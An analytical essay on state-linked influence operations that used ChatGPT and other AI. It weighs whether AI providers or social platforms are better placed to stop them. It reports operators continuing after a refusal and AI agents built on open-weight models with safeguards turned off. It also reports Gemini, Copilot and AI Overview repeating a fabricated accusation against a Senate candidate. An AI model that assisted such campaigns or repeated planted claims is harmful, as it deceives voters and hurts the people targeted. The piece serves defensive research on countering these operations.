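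The operation's greatest success was separate from those articles. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news site picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering Poland. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) attributed the operation's unusually high rating to that public response.

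The operators also circulated fakes in South America. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an audio clip, released during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government issued a denial. Johnson treated such denials and fact-checks as signs of the operation's success, which is reasonable, since officials rarely deny rumors that nobody has heard. But on Nimmo's scale, a story reaches Category 5 when a high-profile person amplifies it, whereas a government that denies a story is trying to stop it.

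A single politician can therefore raise an operation's rating by two categories, however few other people react. Dark Clark's rating of 5 and the Burke Institute's rating of 3 do not show which of the two reached more people or changed more minds. If the fake emails did lead schools to hold the events, they had a concrete effect on behavior that did not depend on likes.

Much of this account comes from the operators' own reports, and they had reasons to exaggerate their success. OpenAI confirmed that the articles about the schools existed, but warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. According to Lautman, they took credit for a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had earlier linked that story to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner Group. OpenAI could not determine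 whether the same organization ran both operations.

### How much of the success was due to AI?

Most of Dark Clark's success did not depend on AI. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write to a superior, and less often for campaign material. Antoniuk (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also used it for forged documents and for scripts for audio recordings. But people had long been able to forge documents and impersonate officials by email, and the center's researchers wrote most of its articles. Without ChatGPT, the operators would probably have worked more slowly and spent longer on paperwork. Linvill told NPR that using ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught.

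AI probably mattered more to Bogus Bylines. Its operators used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write to editors as their seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026. Linvill thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years earlier. His comparison is plausible, and it fits the forecast that AI would help operators who write poorly in their target's language. But the GRU's invented journalists had placed articles without AI.

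OpenAI rated Bogus Bylines' articles Category 4 because they appeared in established outlets, though they often drew few comments or reactions. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that number measures its potential audience, not how many people read the articles. OpenAI had earlier given the same rating to a Chinese operation that planted articles in Latin American media, possibly by paying for them, although it could not establish how many people had engaged with them.

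Some placements also required less deception than others. AI may have helped persuade an editor at the Middle East Monitor, which published at least 21 of the articles and later took down the author pages. One of the invented journalists posted on Daily Kos, an American site, but in a community section where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication.

The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew little attention. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that OpenAI had exposed 30 covert operations and concluded from them that operations that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Bogus Bylines used the same model for both approaches, and its articles rated two categories higher than its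 comments because editors and publishers had run them.

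## Who is better placed to stop these operations, AI providers or distribution platforms?

The most successful operations so far have depended on editors, influencers or accounts that already had followers. This suggests that social networks and other distribution platforms can do more to stop an operation than AI providers can. The evidence mostly supports that view for campaigns built on fake accounts. But some of the campaigns that spread furthest hardly need fake accounts, and an AI provider may be the only company that can detect them in advance.

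### The case for platforms

The 2023 forecast looked for countermeasures at four stages. AI providers control access to the model, while platforms have the most control over whether the text reaches people. An operator banned by a provider loses a source of cheap writing, but the 2023 cost estimates suggest that a government could easily afford to do without it. If a platform removes an established account, the operator loses followers it can't replace by prompting a model.

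The ABC framework, which covers actor, behavior and content, leaves out this difference. In 2020 Alexandre Alaphilippe of EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, proposed adding a D for distribution, because how platforms rank and recommend posts affects how far a message spreads. OpenAI's Fish Food case shows why the addition is useful. Actor, behavior and content were nearly the same for all six tweets, but the one from a large account got far more views than the one from a small account.

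Platforms can also remove a fake account without knowing whether its text came from a person, ChatGPT or a model on the operator's own computer.

### What happened after ChatGPT refused

A case from OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how little a refusal can achieve. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The six-part draft plan included spreading negative comments about Takaichi, sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, and stirring up anger about the cost of living and US tariffs.

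ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped asking. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. Its five topics closely followed the draft, and only the part about Inner Mongolia was missing. The operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the refusal had delayed them by two weeks at most.

It is less clear what they used instead. Investigators found cartoons of Takaichi on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing art, and one account had labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. The cartoons did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. In a separate monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the claim was about the wider program, so it doesn't show that the operators used either model in the Takaichi campaign.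 The user also mentioned 300 operators in the province, who could have written the posts themselves.

The platforms then took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days, by the user's own count. The most viewed meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views, and the tweets typically had no engagement.

Platforms may not deserve credit for this failure, even though they removed the accounts. Most of the unit's other posts had also failed to attract attention, and investigators could not tell how the deleted accounts would have done if they had stayed up.

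### Campaigns that no AI provider can switch off

An operator who downloads a model doesn't have to worry about refusals or bans. In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) described campaigns run by AI agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. The operators built the agents on Chinese open-weight models, usually with the safeguards turned off. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on several social networks and filled them with false posts about politics.

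US officials and security researchers told the Times that states were behind the Chinese and Iranian campaigns, and they traced two others to private companies in Israel. The article, which also ran as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), called the campaigns crude. Most of the details come from anonymous sources, but Meta had also reported in August that operators were building AI into automated systems that needed little human help.

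A platform can still remove the accounts that such agents open. Meta removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts from an Iran-based operation in August, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The accounts posed as everyday Americans and shared anti-Republican memes. The Iranian campaign in the Times article fits the same description, but it may be a different operation.

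AI agents weaken the case that platforms are better placed to stop these operations, too. If software can open accounts by the hundred, an operator can replace a removed account almost as easily as a removed post. Followers should still be hard to replace, but the Iranian campaign's accounts, which were active in the first half of 2026, had nearly 80,000 followers. If most of them were real, the campaign had begun to build an audience within months, despite its crude methods.

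Bans by AI providers are still useful despite open-weight models, because many operators still prefer closed models. The people behind the posts about US data centers, whom OpenAI exposed in June 2026, probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They could have used Chinese models, but they hid their location to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China. OpenAI could not tell why, but the operators must have thought ChatGPT was worth the trouble, so losing it probably hindered them.

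### What AI providers can see

The stronger argument for AI providers is that they can learn about an operation before platforms can act on it. OpenAI had the outline of the Takaichi campaign about two weeks before the status report arrived, and before investigators could find its hashtag anywhere online. Platforms could not have removed the campaign's accounts at that point because the accounts had not posted yet.

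Operators also give chatbots their internal documents. The data center group asked ChatGPT to edit a report about operating on Facebook. The report described how to build believable personas, test topics and formats, keep backup accounts, and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Facebook's investigators would normally have to infer these methods from the accounts' behavior.

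An AI provider can also connect activity on different platforms, each of which sees mainly its own part of a campaign. The Takaichi status report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found related posts on X, Pixiv, Blogspot and YouTube. One X account that used the hashtag had also insulted the Chinese dissident Li Ying months earlier. Another of the user's prompts led to a website that OpenAI had already linked to Spamouflage. Investigators can pass such leads to the platforms, which can then look for accounts that behave similarly.

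An AI provider that bans an operator loses a way to watch them. Because the user still had a working account after the refusal, OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead. If OpenAI had banned the user in mid-October, it would probably have missed the status report and the hashtag. But a provider that waits too long helps the operator with other work in the meantime.

AI providers' knowledge also has large gaps. They see what users type, but they see nothing once an operator moves to a downloaded model. Much of what they do see is accounts of the work that an operation's employees write for their superiors.

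### Has a ban ever made an operation smaller?

Researchers could test a ban's effect by counting an operation's posts and their views for some weeks before and after it. They would also need a similar operation that kept its access, because campaigns often slow down for other reasons. OpenAI's February and June 2026 reports don't make this comparison. They show that the company closed accounts and that many of the campaigns had little reach, but their reach was usually low before the ban.

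Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found that pro-Russia and pro-China inauthentic accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. AI providers were banning operators during those years, which may have contributed to the decline, but X may also have removed accounts, or the operators may have changed their strategy. The company, a contractor that studies such accounts, did not link the decline to bans. It thought the operators were probably using AI to improve their content rather than to produce more of it.

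The decline still fits poorly with the forecast that AI would make campaigns larger. It also makes post counts a poor measure of whether a ban worked, because an operator who writes fewer but better posts may be doing more harm.

When a platform removes an account, readers can no longer see its posts, and no study is needed to show that. A ban by an AI provider doesn't take down anything the operator has already published. Neither measure stops people from opening new accounts, so platforms, like AI providers, would need before-and-after figures to show that they had reduced an operation as a whole.

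### X's 200,000 accounts

On August 27, 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, blaming data centers for rising electricity bills, among other things. Axios published *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) the next day. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X had not said who ran the accounts, how many people they had reached, or what the rest had been doing.

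*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Linvill, at Clemson, checked whether people had seen the posts about data centers. Clemson keeps data from suspended X accounts, and Linvill searched it for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 accounts had no engagement, and each account had posted only two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts.

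Linvill's search covered one hashtag, so some of the other accounts may have done better. But OpenAI had found the same hashtag in its own data center case and given that activity its lowest rating. X's announcement had 3.2 million views by the time Stan wrote about it, so far more people heard about the data center posts from X than from the bots.

The episode partly supports the case for platforms. If X suspended the accounts after two or three posts each, it stopped them before they could gain followers, months before OpenAI published its findings. X's announcement was much less useful because it gave the number of accounts but not their reach, which made a failed campaign look like a possible cause of a real political argument.

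*Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) described how platforms used to remove a network and then give its posts to independent researchers, and sometimes to the public. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Twitter released its last such data on the US midterms on October 26, 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. DiResta called the August announcement X's first public takedown in years.

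Outside researchers added to platforms' findings. A platform can see IP addresses, login patterns and devices, which may show that a network operates from China but don't always show who runs it or whether the government is in charge. Outside researchers could compare several platforms, checked whether anyone had paid attention, and sometimes disagreed with the company about who was responsible. DiResta used to do this work for a living and has an interest in its return, but Linvill's search is a good example of what it adds.

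Researchers now have less data to work with. Patrick Warren told Jackson and Hendrix that many of the tools for studying X return only the number of posts that match a search, whereas Twitter's old system returned the text of the posts. The Storm-1516 study was designed around post counts. The US government has also cut back its work on foreign influence. Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that the Trump administration had dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which it said curtailed free speech.

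### Where removing accounts doesn't help

Platforms can also remove the wrong people. The Chinese user's reports to ChatGPT described provoking the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. In November 2025 X was restricting Hui's account, although OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. In another case, a Chinese official said operators had forged documents from a US county court to get a platform to take something down, though they didn't carry the plan through. Asking platforms to remove more accounts faster is therefore risky, because operators can more easily use a platform against their critics if it acts quickly on complaints.

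Material that real organizations publish is a bigger problem for the platform argument. When the Bogus Bylines operators placed an article in an established outlet, it appeared on the outlet's own website, and the outlet or its readers could share it from genuine accounts, so a social network looking for fake accounts would find none. The network could limit links to the article, but then it would be suppressing a news outlet's work, often without knowing that the author didn't exist. That left the outlet's editors to act, and the operators had fooled them.

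OpenAI could see this operation because the people running it wrote their letters to editors with ChatGPT. For the same reason, it could see Dark Clark's reports on the emails to schools in Lima, which never had to pass through a social network. Platforms are therefore weakest against the approach with which AI-enabled operations have received some of their highest ratings. AI providers can catch it only if the operator uses their product, but they can then warn the outlet.

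### When chatbots spread the story

The roles of AI providers and distribution platforms overlapped in October 2026, although both sides of the dispute assume that providers help write propaganda and platforms distribute it. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516.

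By the next morning, X had removed the account. NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, tested several AI tools that morning and found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot still repeated the accusation. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results, though the pages it cited did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms a month earlier.

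Brandt argued that chatbots made the story seem authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The first point is plausible, but no figures support the second. The only large audience on record is the one on X, and nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many people asked the chatbots about Talarico that morning.

Operators may also be deliberately planting material for chatbots. Drozdiak described a July 2026 study by CASM Technology, a British research company, which found that Russian actors had targeted chatbots on purpose. The chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, or about one in six. This high rate depends on which questions the researchers asked. People who ask about dinner or homework won't encounter Russian propaganda, so the share of all conversations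 affected must be far smaller. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) said only that language models "occasionally" link to material from foreign information operations.

It is also hard to tell whether an operation got its claims into chatbots deliberately or by luck. Brandt thought Storm-1516 might have benefited from the chatbots incidentally, and pointed to a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have not yet published anything. A chatbot that searches the web for a new accusation may find only what the accusers have published. Many news organizations make this worse by blocking AI companies from collecting their articles.

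If a data void is to blame, the chatbot should stop repeating the story soon after reporters debunk it, but if operators have planted it more deeply, the chatbot should keep repeating it. Brandt's remedy, which is for chatbots to warn users when information is scarce or poorly sourced, would help most in the first case. Google and Microsoft would have to make that change, since social networks don't control the chatbots.

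### What each side would have to share

Platforms have the better means of cutting off an audience, and AI providers have the better view of what an operator is planning. Each needs information that the other holds:

| Who holds the data | What they would have to share | What others could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Text that operators generated, planned hashtags, names of invented authors, dates of bans | Platforms could find linked accounts, and editors could check their contributors |
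| Platforms | Removed posts with their dates and engagement, and technical signs that connect accounts | Providers could look for the same operators among their users, and researchers could measure reach |
| Companies that run chatbots | How often their tools repeated a false story, and which sources they used | Researchers could compare the chatbots' audience with the one on social media |

Some of this would expose private information about people who turn out to be innocent, so companies would have to restrict who sees prompts and login records. Sharing also carries political risks. Sarah Rogers, a US State Department official, has described earlier cooperation between government and researchers as "censorship-by-proxy". DiResta, who helped run the project in question, replied that the government had sent it 15 relevant tips in 2020 and that the researchers thought nine were worth raising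 with a platform. She said the platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of what the project sent. Publishing what each party passed on, and what the recipient did about it, would let people judge such disputes.

It would also let researchers find out whether bans work. If OpenAI gave them the date it banned an operator, and X gave them weekly counts of posts and views for that operator's accounts, they could see whether either number fell after the ban.
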